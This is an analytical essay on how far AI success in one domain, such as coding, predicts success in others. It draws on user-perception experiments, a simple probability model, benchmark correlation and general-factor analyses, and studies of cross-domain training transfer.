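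Evidence is mixed on whether some kinds of AI failure put people off more than others. In a field experiment with a parenting-advice chatbot, Dreyfuss and Raux showed current and expecting parents equally useless answers, some with more understandable mistakes than others. After the less understandable mistakes, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after the more understandable ones. But *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found no clear effect of this kind when 577 people bid real money to use a diagram-drawing tool. Those who had seen it fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could easily be chance.

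This result is evidence against a general aversion to strange mistakes. It is only weak evidence about what people infer from success on a hard task, because the experiment varied only which tasks the tool failed. Dreyfuss and Raux had found that difficulty mattered about half as much after failures as after successes.

### One ability or several

Asking people about several subjects is a more direct way to test whether they assume an AI has a single level of ability. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an "AI system". Two-thirds of them then learned the true scores.

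Without that feedback, people expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, but another person to beat them by only 0.8. With the feedback, they corrected their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly afterwards. By the end, they still rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 questions above an equally accurate person.

Kelly and colleagues analysed the estimates with item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. They found that people noticed strengths and weaknesses, but expected an AI's abilities in the four subjects to be much more closely correlated than a person's, when the true correlations were similar for AIs and people. For example, people who saw a weak AI's first results lowered their estimates in all four subjects, although they had already been underestimating it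 in mathematics and video games.

However, the "AI system" was a mix of models. To match the human scores, the researchers chose a suitable model for each subject from versions of UnifiedQA (a question-answering model) and GPT-3. Participants who expected one system to be about equally good at everything were therefore judging scores that could come from several. This makes their expectation seem less foolish than it does in the paper, but it doesn't explain why they kept it after so much feedback.

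A newer experiment found that people's beliefs about an AI assistant's ability carry over from one task to the next, even when a single assistant appears to do every task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. People who ended one task ten points more confident in the assistant began the next task, which was unrelated, three to four points more confident. Within each task, people adjusted their confidence in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence warranted.

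### Whether the habit will outlast the models

The three main studies used outdated models (ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-3 and Llama-2) that made mistakes current models rarely make. Dreyfuss and Raux warn that their results for ChatGPT do not describe newer systems. If AI came to do everything that people find easy, it would no longer be a mistake to infer from its success at a hard task that it can also do easy ones.

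This habit of generalising will probably outlast any particular model. Biswas and colleagues scripted their assistant's answers, so their result does not depend on how good any real model was, and their participants were people of the mid-2020s who had every opportunity to use chatbots. But Vafa and colleagues expect the way people generalise to change as they learn more about AI. The diagram experiment gave a hint of this in an exploratory subgroup finding that easy mistakes put off mainly the people who rarely read or watched anything about AI.

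Better models could also make some errors harder to correct. Users quickly learn that a model cannot count the letters in a word, but weak taste or judgment, which Mollick still found in the newest models, is harder to notice.

Overrating AI could do more harm for a time as AI systems get larger. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who uses AI on several projects. In the model, a larger AI always improves the combined output if the worker judges it correctly. But a worker who overrates the AI puts too little effort into each project, and over some range a larger AI makes the combined output worse. Qi and Wang derive this result from assumptions rather than data, so it shows only that such a loss is possible.

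### How much one success should count

None of these experiments can settle how far people *should* generalise, because that depends on how strongly AI's abilities in different domains are actually correlated. A simple probability model makes this relationship exact.

Give each domain a score, and suppose that AI has reached human level there if the score is above zero. The score is the sum of two parts:

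score = √r × G + √(1 − r) × E

G is the part that all domains share, such as general reasoning ability. E is the part specific to each domain, such as the quality of the training data for accounting. G and every domain's E are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero. Each domain's prior chance of success (its chance before any evidence) is therefore one half. The weights are chosen so that the scores of any two domains have correlation r. At r = 0 the domains have nothing in common, and at r = 1 they all succeed or fail together.

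Now suppose that AI succeeds in domain A, which the observer named before seeing any results. The chance that it has also succeeded in domain B is

P(B given A) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula can be derived geometrically. Let x be A's score. B's score is then r × x + √(1 − r²) × y, where y is an independent draw from the same bell curve as x. The point (x, y) is therefore equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre of the plane. A succeeds if the point falls in the right-hand half of the plane, and B succeeds if it falls in another half, turned from the first by an angle of arccos(r). The two halves overlap in a wedge with an angle of π − arccos(r). If A succeeds, the point lies in a half-plane, which spans an angle of π, so the chance that it also lies in the wedge is 1 − arccos(r)/π. This equals the formula above, since arccos(r) = π/2 − arcsin(r).

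A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable value to try first, because people's scores on different cognitive tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). AI may be more or less uniform than people are, so correlations measured between AI benchmarks would be a better guide. At r = 0.5, arcsin(r) is π/6, and success in A raises the chance of success in B from 50% to 67%.

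General automation needs success in many domains. At r = 0.5, the shared part G and each domain's separate part E have equal weight, and a domain succeeds whenever G is greater than −E. All n domains succeed if G is greater than all n values of −E. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, G and these n values are n + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that all n domains succeed is therefore 1/(n + 1), which is 1/11 for ten domains.

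The chance that all ten domains succeed is 1/11, or about 9%. If the domains were independent it would be about 0.1%, so even a moderate correlation makes complete success far more likely. Learning that the named domain succeeded rules out half the possibilities, but none in which all ten succeed, so it doubles the chance of complete success to 18%.

AI's success in a domain named in advance is thus fairly good evidence that it can do some other kinds of work. On average, it will also have succeeded in six of the other nine domains. That one success is much weaker evidence that AI can do them all, which still has a probability well below one half.

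Testing a second domain is very informative. At r = 0.5, the model matches Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession, in which the chance of success in the next domain is (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n domains named in advance. If AI also succeeds in the second domain, the chance for a third rises from 67% to 75%. If it fails, the chance drops to 50%, the same as before any domain was tested.

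The estimate for B also depends on the starting point. Someone who thought AI had a 10% chance of having reached human level in each domain should raise their estimate for B to about 32% after a success in A, which is a threefold increase but still leaves B unlikely. Two people who start from different estimates can therefore agree on what a demonstration shows and disagree about what will happen next.

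The model also suggests that participants in the experiment with the simulated assistant may have been more rational than the researchers concluded. At r = 0.5, B has a 67% chance of success if A succeeded and 33% if A failed. A person who becomes ten points more confident about A should therefore become about 3.3 points more confident about B, which is close to the three to four points that participants carried over. Participants thought they were dealing with one assistant, so they had some reason to expect its abilities to be correlated, although Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because they regard the tasks as unrelated. The comparison is loose because participants were estimating how often the assistant was right, while the model concerns whether AI has reached human level.

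### When success decides which domain people see

These figures all rest on the assumption that the observer chose domain A before knowing the result. Usually, the observer hears about a domain because AI succeeded in it, which is a *selection effect*. For example, a company tries its agents on many kinds of work and announces what went well, or journalists write about the field in which AI has made the most progress.

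Suppose a company tests its agent in ten domains, picks one of the successes at random and announces it. If there are no successes, it announces nothing. When the company announces a success, observers learn which domain it was in, but they are not told how the agent did in the other nine.

At r = 0.5, the expected share of successes among those nine is exactly 50%, the same as before the announcement. By the ranking argument, G is equally likely to take any place among the eleven draws, from smallest to largest, and its place determines how many domains succeed. Every number of successes from zero to ten therefore has a chance of 1/11. The announcement rules out zero, so each number from one to ten now has a chance of 1/10, and the average is 5.5. Subtracting the announced success leaves an average of 4.5 among the other nine.

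Learning that AI has succeeded in at least one of ten domains raises the chance that it has succeeded in all ten only from 9% to 10%, because there was already a 91% chance of at least one success. Success in a domain named in advance had only a 50% chance, so it is much stronger evidence that AI has succeeded in all ten.

Two people can watch an AI agent close the same set of books and rightly draw different conclusions about whether AI will succeed at law. Someone who had asked a year earlier whether AI would be able to do accounts should now put the chance at 67%, while someone who saw only the announcement should stay at 50%. Neither the quality of the accounts nor checking them again changes this.

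Most real demonstrations fall between these two cases. A test is close to the first if the researchers chose its tasks before running any model, particularly if they publish all the results. A product launch is closer to the second. AI developers also had technical and commercial reasons to begin with programming, so it was not a random choice.

What a company leaves out of an announcement can also be informative. Suppose it shows an agent doing the accounts but would have preferred to show one running a hospital's admissions office. The admissions agent may well have failed, so the announcement should *lower* expectations for that kind of work. The omission is weaker evidence if the company never tried admissions work.

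### How the answer changes with the correlation

The table gives results for ten domains at different values of r. "Named" means the observer chose the domain in advance, and "announced" means the company picked one of its successes.

| Correlation r | Chance for another domain (named) | Expected share of the other nine (announced) | All ten, before any news | All ten (named) | All ten (announced) |
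|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 44% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 45% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 9% | 18% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 61% | 23% | 46% | 30% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The first row shows 44% rather than 50%, even though the domains are independent, because the company picks a success to announce. On average five of the ten domains succeed, so setting aside the announced one leaves about four successes among the other nine. A positive correlation has the opposite effect, since a success suggests that the shared part is strong. The two effects cancel exactly at r = 0.5, however many domains there are. At lower correlations an announced success slightly reduces the success rate we should expect in the other domains, and at higher ones it increases that rate.

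A hand-picked success can therefore still support some extrapolation. Someone with good reason to think that the correlation r is 0.8 should raise the expected share from 50% to 61% after seeing one. The argument then depends on the evidence for that high correlation, and the demonstration adds little.

Kelly and colleagues found that people overestimate how closely an AI's abilities go together. The table also shows that this mistake matters more when the conclusion covers all work than when it covers one more domain. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and someone assumes 0.8. After a success in a named domain, that person gives the next domain an 80% chance of success when the right figure is 67%, which is a modest error. But the same person gives a 46% chance of success in all ten domains when the right figure is 18%.

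### What the probability model leaves out

The model leaves out time. It only considers whether AI has reached human level in a domain, so a 67% chance for law could refer to six months from now or fifteen years from now. The prior of one half only makes sense for a specific date, such as the end of 2028, and a later date would usually mean a higher prior for every domain. AI may also later succeed in a domain where it fails today. Forecasts like Shumer's are mainly about speed, so they need evidence about how quickly AI is improving in different domains.

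It also makes all domains equally difficult. Suppose instead that AI had only a 10% chance of succeeding in A, and succeeded. At r = 0.5, this raises the chance of success in B from 50% to 84%, because such a surprising success suggests a very strong shared part. If AI had a 90% chance in A, success there would raise the chance for B only to 54%. People are therefore right to be more impressed by hard successes. The mistake Dreyfuss and Raux found is that people judge difficulty by what is hard for people. Many law students fail the bar exam, but it may be one of the profession's easier tests for an AI that has processed thousands of legal textbooks.

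Finally, the model has one shared part and the same correlation for every pair of domains, whereas real domains share different things. Accounting has much more in common with payroll than with nursing. If the correlation were 0.8 between accounting and payroll and 0.2 between accounting and nursing, success in accounting would raise the probability of success in payroll to 80% and in nursing to only 56%. Ten successes in office work would still leave a good deal of doubt about nursing, because they would all be evidence about much the same shared part.

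## Whether one general ability lies behind results in different domains

How much one success should change a forecast depends on how strongly AI's abilities in different domains are correlated. Researchers estimate this by checking whether models that do well on one *benchmark* (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) also do well on others. They generally do. This supports step 2 of the argument, that what makes an agent succeed is general, but the support is weaker than it first appears from the figures.

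### Correlations, components and the general factor

Suppose that four models take three tests and get these scores out of 100:

| | Coding | Law | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Model 3 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Model 4 | 80 | 80 | 60 |

The average on every test is 50. We can compare coding with law by subtracting 50 from every score, multiplying each model's two differences, and adding the products, which gives (−30 × −10) + (−10 × −30) + (10 × 10) + (30 × 30) = 1,600. The largest total that scores with this spread could produce is 2,000, so the *correlation* is 1,600/2,000, or 0.8. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores lie on a rising straight line, while unrelated scores have a correlation of about 0.

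The same calculation gives 0.8 for coding and pictures and 0.6 for law and pictures. A *correlation matrix* lists these figures in a grid for every pair of tests. Many studies use *rank correlations*, which are calculated the same way but from each model's rank on a test instead of its score.

*Principal component analysis* describes the scores more simply. It gives each test a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores, choosing the weights that spread the models' totals as far apart as possible. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always increase the spread.) In the example, the best weights are 0.61 for coding and 0.56 each for law and pictures. These totals, called the first component, account for 82% of the variance, the usual measure of how much scores differ, so a single number per model captures most of the differences between the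 models' scores.

The second component, which must be unrelated to the first, is here the difference between law and pictures, and it accounts for another 13%. Models 1 and 4 do better at law than at pictures, and models 2 and 3 do the opposite.

Researchers often call a component a *general factor* when it is much larger than the rest and gives every test a positive weight. The idea comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and explained this by proposing a single general intelligence. In people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in test scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

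Krakauer separates the statistical pattern, which is well established, from the claim that a single capacity causes it. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the pattern can arise without such a capacity if each test draws on many small abilities and shares some of them with other tests. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills and every test uses 50 of them, picked at random. Two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5 even though no general ability exists.

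### What AI benchmarks show

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared 15 benchmarks in pairs, choosing them so that every pair had at least five models in common. Model rankings were only slightly more similar between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, than between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. The median rank correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. By the arcsine formula in the previous section, a model in the top half on one benchmark would be in the top half on another about four times in five within a category and about three times in four across categories.

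Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis in which one large component explains about half the variance in benchmark scores. The benchmarks that contribute most to this component all have positive weights of similar size. They include graduate-level science questions, programming exercises and competition mathematics.

The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It gives positive weights to tests in which an agent operates a computer or does office tasks at a simulated company, and negative weights to tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern at once as "Claude", Anthropic's models, so the component was nicknamed "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the lowest was OpenAI's GPT-5.

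Other analyses give the general factor an even larger share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts it at 75% for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) puts it at 79% for recent leading models. The share depends a good deal on which models and tests are included. A large share may also mean that many benchmarks measure much the same thing, an interpretation given in the first paper. Ten tests of the same ability would produce a large general factor but would be little help in predicting performance on anything else.

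### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because one component captures so much, Epoch AI also publishes a single capability score for each model. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A computer program searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known results, which in the paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests.

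The formula fits quite well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, but its errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted at repairing real software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that uses images, where Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues accept that no single number can fully describe what a model can do, but chose one for simplicity.

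The index now combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI explains that the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 because those numbers were convenient. A score of 150 therefore has no fixed relation to what a professional can do, and neither do the separate scores that Epoch AI gives for mathematics and software. A mathematics score of 160 means that the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with a general score of 160 would be expected to do. A model that scores 160 in both mathematics and software may therefore be closer to professionals in one field than in the other.

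### What the correlations leave out

Part of the correlation between benchmarks comes from mixing old and new models. Suppose four models from 2023 score 15 or 25 on each of two tests, with one model for each possible pair of scores. Four models from 2026 score 75 or 85, also with one for each pair. Within each year the correlation between the tests is 0, but across all eight models it is 0.97, because the 2026 models score much higher on both tests.

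Real data have the same problem. Epoch AI warns that METR's time-horizon results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and two models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. It also concludes that its data cannot settle whether capability has one dimension or several, because too few models have taken the same tests.

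Removing the trend shrinks the general factor but does not eliminate it. When Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time from five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the mean correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, similarly corrected for model size across 4,395 models and 19 kinds of reasoning task, and the average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining correlations are still substantial, so a model that is good at one thing for its age or size tends to be good at others.

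A more serious problem is that the extrapolation depends on how models compare with people, and correlations only compare models with one another. For example, four models might reach human level on 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% of tasks in software, and on 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of tasks in running a construction site. The correlation between the two domains would be exactly 1, because each five-point gain in software comes with a one-point gain in construction. Yet even the best model, which matches professionals on nearly every software task, would match them on almost none of the construction tasks.

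Under the index formula, even a perfect rank correlation between two domains provides little information about timing. For the best model to go from 5% to 95% in the second domain, C must rise by about 5.9/α, where α is the domain's slope. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that C was rising by 0.55 a year for the leading models. At that rate, the rise would take nearly 11 years if the slope were 1 and less than three if it were 4, even though the models would rank in the same order in both domains in either case.

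This is also why Epoch AI's figure of 0.68 cannot replace r in the previous section's probability model. In that model, success meant reaching human level. A benchmark correlation is instead based on how far each score is from the average AI model's score, which may be far above human level in one domain and far below it in another.

Finally, the correlations cover only work that has a benchmark. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matched 452 public benchmarks to the 41 general work activities in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Seventeen activities, all physical or managerial, had no benchmark. Some of the matches for the other 24 are loose. Many of the 21 benchmarks for "Assisting and Caring for Others" are versions of a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and one of the two for "Developing Objectives and Strategies" is the American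 bar exam.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) mapped 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks onto 1,016 occupations. It notes that even benchmarks aimed at work have no standard way of classifying that work, which makes it hard to tell which domains they cover. A general factor found in science questions, mathematics and code may well extend to contract review, which is also written work on a computer. There are hardly any data on whether it extends to a nurse's work on the ward.

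### One factor or several

Some researchers think the single factor is partly an illusion. In Kearns's data, a standard factor analysis, which models only the variation that tests share, found one dominant factor with 72% of that variation and a second with 16%. Kearns then converted the scores to allow for the S-shaped curve and added model size as an explicit cause. This analysis found no dominant factor, but two large ones with 41% and 36%, and a third with 14% that covered much the same tasks as the earlier second factor. The largest was associated with simple counting and reading formulas, the next with reasoning and recognizing things like sarcasm, and the third with keeping track of many steps, which mostly the biggest models could do.

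Kearns concludes that the general factor was mainly a stand-in for size. The results support this less well than they seem to. Almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%) appeared when Kearns converted the scores but left size out, so the conversion seems to account for most of the result. In *One Capability or Many?*, a similar conversion instead made the leading component larger. The number of factors an analysis finds evidently depends on the method and the models, so a count from one data set is weak evidence about the number in another.

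Even if the general factor reflected only model size, the extrapolation could still hold, because developers could improve performance in every domain at once by building larger models. But the evidence for general automation would then come from the effect of size, and an impressive result in one domain would add little to it.

Krakauer argues that the general factor was real but is weakening. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance on five benchmarks. Among seven released over the next six months, it accounted for 77%. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers moved from a single approach of building ever larger models to adding separate training for code, tools and long reasoning.

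Seven models per period is very few, and the second component never passed a test against randomly shuffled data, as Krakauer acknowledges. Krakauer's evidence that models gain one ability at the expense of another is weaker still. After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the general factor, so what is left of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests, this arithmetic alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, whether or not any trade-off exists.

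Competition mathematics and graduate-level science remained positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and short programming problems. Like Claudiness, these correlations suggest real but modest differences in what models are good at.

The case for several dimensions of ability becomes much stronger when people take the same tests as AI models. Most people find the abstract visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark easy but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models do well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles, so no single scale can rank both groups correctly on both tests.

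An unofficial extension of the index therefore uses four scales, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests, and places groups of people on each. On these scales, the best models in late August 2026 were above every human group in scientific knowledge, about level with skilled non-specialists in agentic work, and between average people and experts on abstract puzzles. Stronger models have come out since, so the exact positions are out of date. The unevenness matters for the extrapolation because a model far above experts on one scale was still below them on another.

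The case for these four particular scales is weaker than the case for having more than one. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and repeated runs of the analysis produced the same scales only after the analysts added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as non-specialists at everything. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the human groups differently. The fourth scale may mostly reflect which tests researchers stopped using.

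None of these analyses explains why scores rise together. Epoch AI's post on Claudiness describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, tasks that look unrelated depend on one underlying ability, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

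A domain that nobody is working on would improve anyway in the deep world, but in the contingent world it would stay behind until someone paid for the data and training. That might never happen for a small profession whose work leaves few written records. Epoch AI's analyst takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. That comparison dates from 2025 and concerns one company's priorities.

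One test proposed in the post is to give models an unusual task they have not practised and see whether the scores still follow the general factor. But outsiders do not know what the models have practised, and a new benchmark gets more attention when the best models fail it. Training a model in one domain and testing it in another is a more direct test of transfer.

### Why some successes predict more than others

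A correlation between scores is the same in both directions, so coding scores predict mathematics scores exactly as well as the reverse. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that prediction from transcripts, the full records of how a model went about a task, works much better in one direction than the other.

The researchers began with tasks that had become too easy. The three strongest models of the previous six months had all solved them. The researchers kept only correct solutions so that the judge, a language model, could not tell models apart by their mistakes. The judge read two models' solutions to the same task and picked the one that seemed to come from the more capable model. The researchers used these choices and the older models' known abilities to estimate how well each newer model would do on harder tasks in science, mathematics, coding and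 cybersecurity.

For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the predictions had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 when every newer model was assumed to be as good as the average older one. Knowing how a model solves an easy task therefore helps a lot to predict whether it can solve a hard one.

The researchers then used transcripts from one domain to predict ability in another. Coding and cybersecurity transcripts predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as those domains' own transcripts did. But science transcripts predicted coding ability with 11 times the error of coding transcripts, and mathematics transcripts did so with 18 times the error. The error with mathematics transcripts was 2.52, compared with 2.14 from assuming that all the newer models were average.

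A long piece of agentic work is probably better evidence of what else a model can do than an exam result is. An agent repairing software has to read, reason, plan, use tools and recover from its own errors, and the transcript shows all of it. Answering a science question may require only reasoning. A large software project is therefore better evidence than a gold medal in mathematics of whether a model can close a company's books, especially if the developer publishes the full record of the project.

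The experiment cannot show whether the subject or the format caused the difference, because all the coding and cybersecurity tasks were agentic and none of the mathematics and science tasks were. A long accounting task might be just as informative as a long coding task. The judge was also fallible. In one physics example, it preferred a solution for its detailed derivation and missed an error in the solution.

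The method also failed when a new kind of model appeared. In early 2025, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were far better at mathematics than judges calibrated on older models had predicted. Every prediction also relied on older models' measured abilities in the domain being predicted. Software transcripts could help estimate a model's ability in mathematics because earlier models had already taken mathematics tests. Estimating its ability to run a construction site in the same way would first require a test of running construction sites.

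## Whether training in one domain improves work in others, and why coding came first

Whether success in one domain helps cause success in another depends largely on whether training transfers between them. In 2026, several research groups measured this by testing a model in one domain before and after training it in another. The results ranged from clear benefit to clear harm.

### From office work to software

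The most encouraging result comes from Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion weights, on 363 office tasks. The tasks involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, often several at once, but no software engineering. The model first learned to imitate 3,000 high-scoring records of another model, Kimi K2.6, doing these tasks. Then, during reinforcement learning, it attempted each task eight times, and a program scored every attempt by the share of requirements it met.

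The researchers tested the model on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 problems from real software projects. After training, the share it solved at the first attempt rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. On 40 office tasks held back from training, the share rose from 10.0% to 27.5%. The trained model solved 77 software problems that the original had failed, but the net gain was about 42, so it must also have failed about 35 that the original had solved.

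Ritchie and colleagues think that office training strengthened four behaviours that any long task requires, and they give examples from office work as well as from software:

- Forming goals means turning a broad request into the right next step. One task asked how often clicks on a homepage led to store views. The original model divided clicks by store views, remarked that rates above 100% were strange, and carried on. The trained model divided store views by clicks.
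- Building state means collecting the relevant facts and keeping an accurate picture of them. When it had to work out growth rates from a workbook, the original model threw away the cells that contained formulas because they did not look like numbers. The trained model reopened the workbook and read the calculated values.
- Keeping goals stable means holding on to a requirement while solving a smaller problem. In a timetable that allowed only second-year courses, the original model correctly ruled out a statistics course, then added it back later to fix an overloaded semester.
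- Verifying means finding out whether the work is really finished. The original model made a list of 44 history books from part of a library's catalogue and checked the list, but never checked whether it had read the whole catalogue. The trained model did.

Some measurements across all the software problems fit this account. After training, the model ran a formal test in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and its fixes added about a quarter as many lines of code as before. But the researchers identified the four behaviours by studying cases where training had turned a failure into a success, so these examples illustrate the explanation but don't test it.

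The researchers describe the cause as a hypothesis. They trained one model once, did not compare training on office tasks with an equal amount of software training, and did not vary the features of the tasks to see which ones mattered. The model may simply have become more persistent. Imitating another agent, Kimi K2.6, could also have taught it good working habits whatever the subject. The researchers compared the model only before and after both stages of training, so their results do not isolate the effect of imitation.

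Also, the experiment tested transfer from office work to software, whereas the usual argument is about transfer from software to office work. Transfer, unlike correlation, can be stronger in one direction than the other.

### When training in one domain harms others

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found the opposite effect in much smaller models. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, and four simulated worlds described in text. The tasks in these worlds were household chores, online shopping, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and science experiments. The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning in one world and tested it in all four. The table shows the change in its success rate, in percentage points.

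| Trained on | Household | Shopping | Box puzzle | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | +60.6 | −7.8 | −4.3 | −8.0 |
| Shopping | −4.9 | +28.7 | −5.1 | −4.2 |
| Box puzzle | −1.9 | −4.3 | +35.7 | −5.0 |
| Laboratory | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.1 | +20.2 |

Training improved performance a great deal in the world where it took place and lowered it somewhat in every other. The largest drop was in the laboratory world after training in the household world, even though both involve similar handling of objects. This illustrates why the similarity people see between two domains is a poor guide to whether training in one will help in the other.

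Liu and colleagues found that training harmed a model's other abilities least when the training environment gave it a lot of information to sort through and required long plans. The environment's realism mattered less. To test the first factor, the researchers added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to half of the practice attempts. Ordinary training on shopping tasks had lowered the model's success rate on household tasks from 21.9% to 17.0%, but training with the added details raised it to 25.8%. Letting the model write out its reasoning also helped preserve its other abilities.

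The model's earlier practice also affected the results. Before the training in the table, it had warmed up on records from three of the worlds, but none from the box puzzle. Compared with a version that had skipped the warm-up, it lost less of its ability at household chores and shopping, which the warm-up had covered, but more of its ability at the puzzle. After shopping training, its success at the puzzle fell by 36%, while the other version's rose by 2%. If large models behave similarly, training on a few professions could slightly worsen a model's work in professions the developer left out.

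Surge AI's and Meta's results may differ because Surge AI used a larger model and more varied tasks, but neither study varied these factors separately. Surge AI's model had 15 times as many weights as Meta's, and its tasks fell into 27 categories, so a trick that worked with only one spreadsheet tool would have earned little reward. Developers of leading models also train on many kinds of work together, which is closer to Surge AI's experiment than to Meta's.

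### Lessons that an agent writes down

Both of these experiments changed the model's weights, which can affect everything the model does. An agent can also write down what it learned as a *skill*, a file of instructions that it reads before later tasks. This leaves the weights unchanged, so if the file hurts performance in another domain, the company can leave it out.

In *GDPevo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) built office tasks around invented company rules, such as a particular expiry date for invoices, that no model could know in advance. An agent practised on five tasks, wrote a skill and then attempted five new tasks that combined the same rules differently. In the same business setting, skills raised average scores by up to 16 points. The researchers then tried skills across three domains: customer records, business operations and finance.

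How well skills transferred between domains depended on how the agent learned them. When it studied the correct answers, its skills lowered scores in five of the six cross-domain pairs, by as much as 5.0 points. When it made its own attempts and saw only their scores, its skills raised scores in half of the pairs, and the largest drop was 1.0 point. A skill learned from business operations raised finance scores by 6.5 points, almost as much as it raised operations scores.

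Zhou and colleagues suggest that an agent memorises one company's rules when it learns from correct answers, but draws more general lessons from attempts and scores. That may be right, but each comparison used only five test tasks, run three times. One skill learned from customer records helped with finance more than twice as much as with customer records, so the differences could plausibly be due to chance.

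Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2026) had better results in *AutoRefine*. Their system turns experience into rules, skills or small helper agents, and leaves the main model, GPT-5.6-terra, unchanged. They tested lessons from each of five domains, including finance, healthcare and operations, on all five, and scores improved in all 25 combinations. The average gain was 14.2 points when the lessons came from the same domain and 7.0 points when they came from another. Lessons from healthcare raised scores in operations by only 1.4 points.

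One reason may be that the system keeps a lesson only if it corrects earlier failures without harming performance on tasks that had gone well. When the researchers removed this check in a separate travel-planning test, success fell from 81% to 64%. The design of the transfer test also made transfer easier, because it preserved the structure of a workflow when the subject changed. Real professions may have less in common. Each figure also comes from a single run.

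Training on one kind of office work can therefore improve performance on others, but the gain is usually much smaller than in the original domain, and training sometimes makes performance elsewhere worse. This is hard to reconcile with Shumer's claim that AI "gets better at everything simultaneously", at least if the claim is about the effects of training in one domain. Pretraining could still improve many domains at once, but then success in one would not cause progress in the others.

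### Why coding came first

When transfer between domains is limited, the special features of the first domain matter a great deal. Coding had unusual advantages, so AI's success at it is weaker evidence of general ability than success in a typical profession would be.

Its best-known advantage is the one that Kahn described: a computer can test thousands of attempted programs cheaply, though the tests can miss faults.

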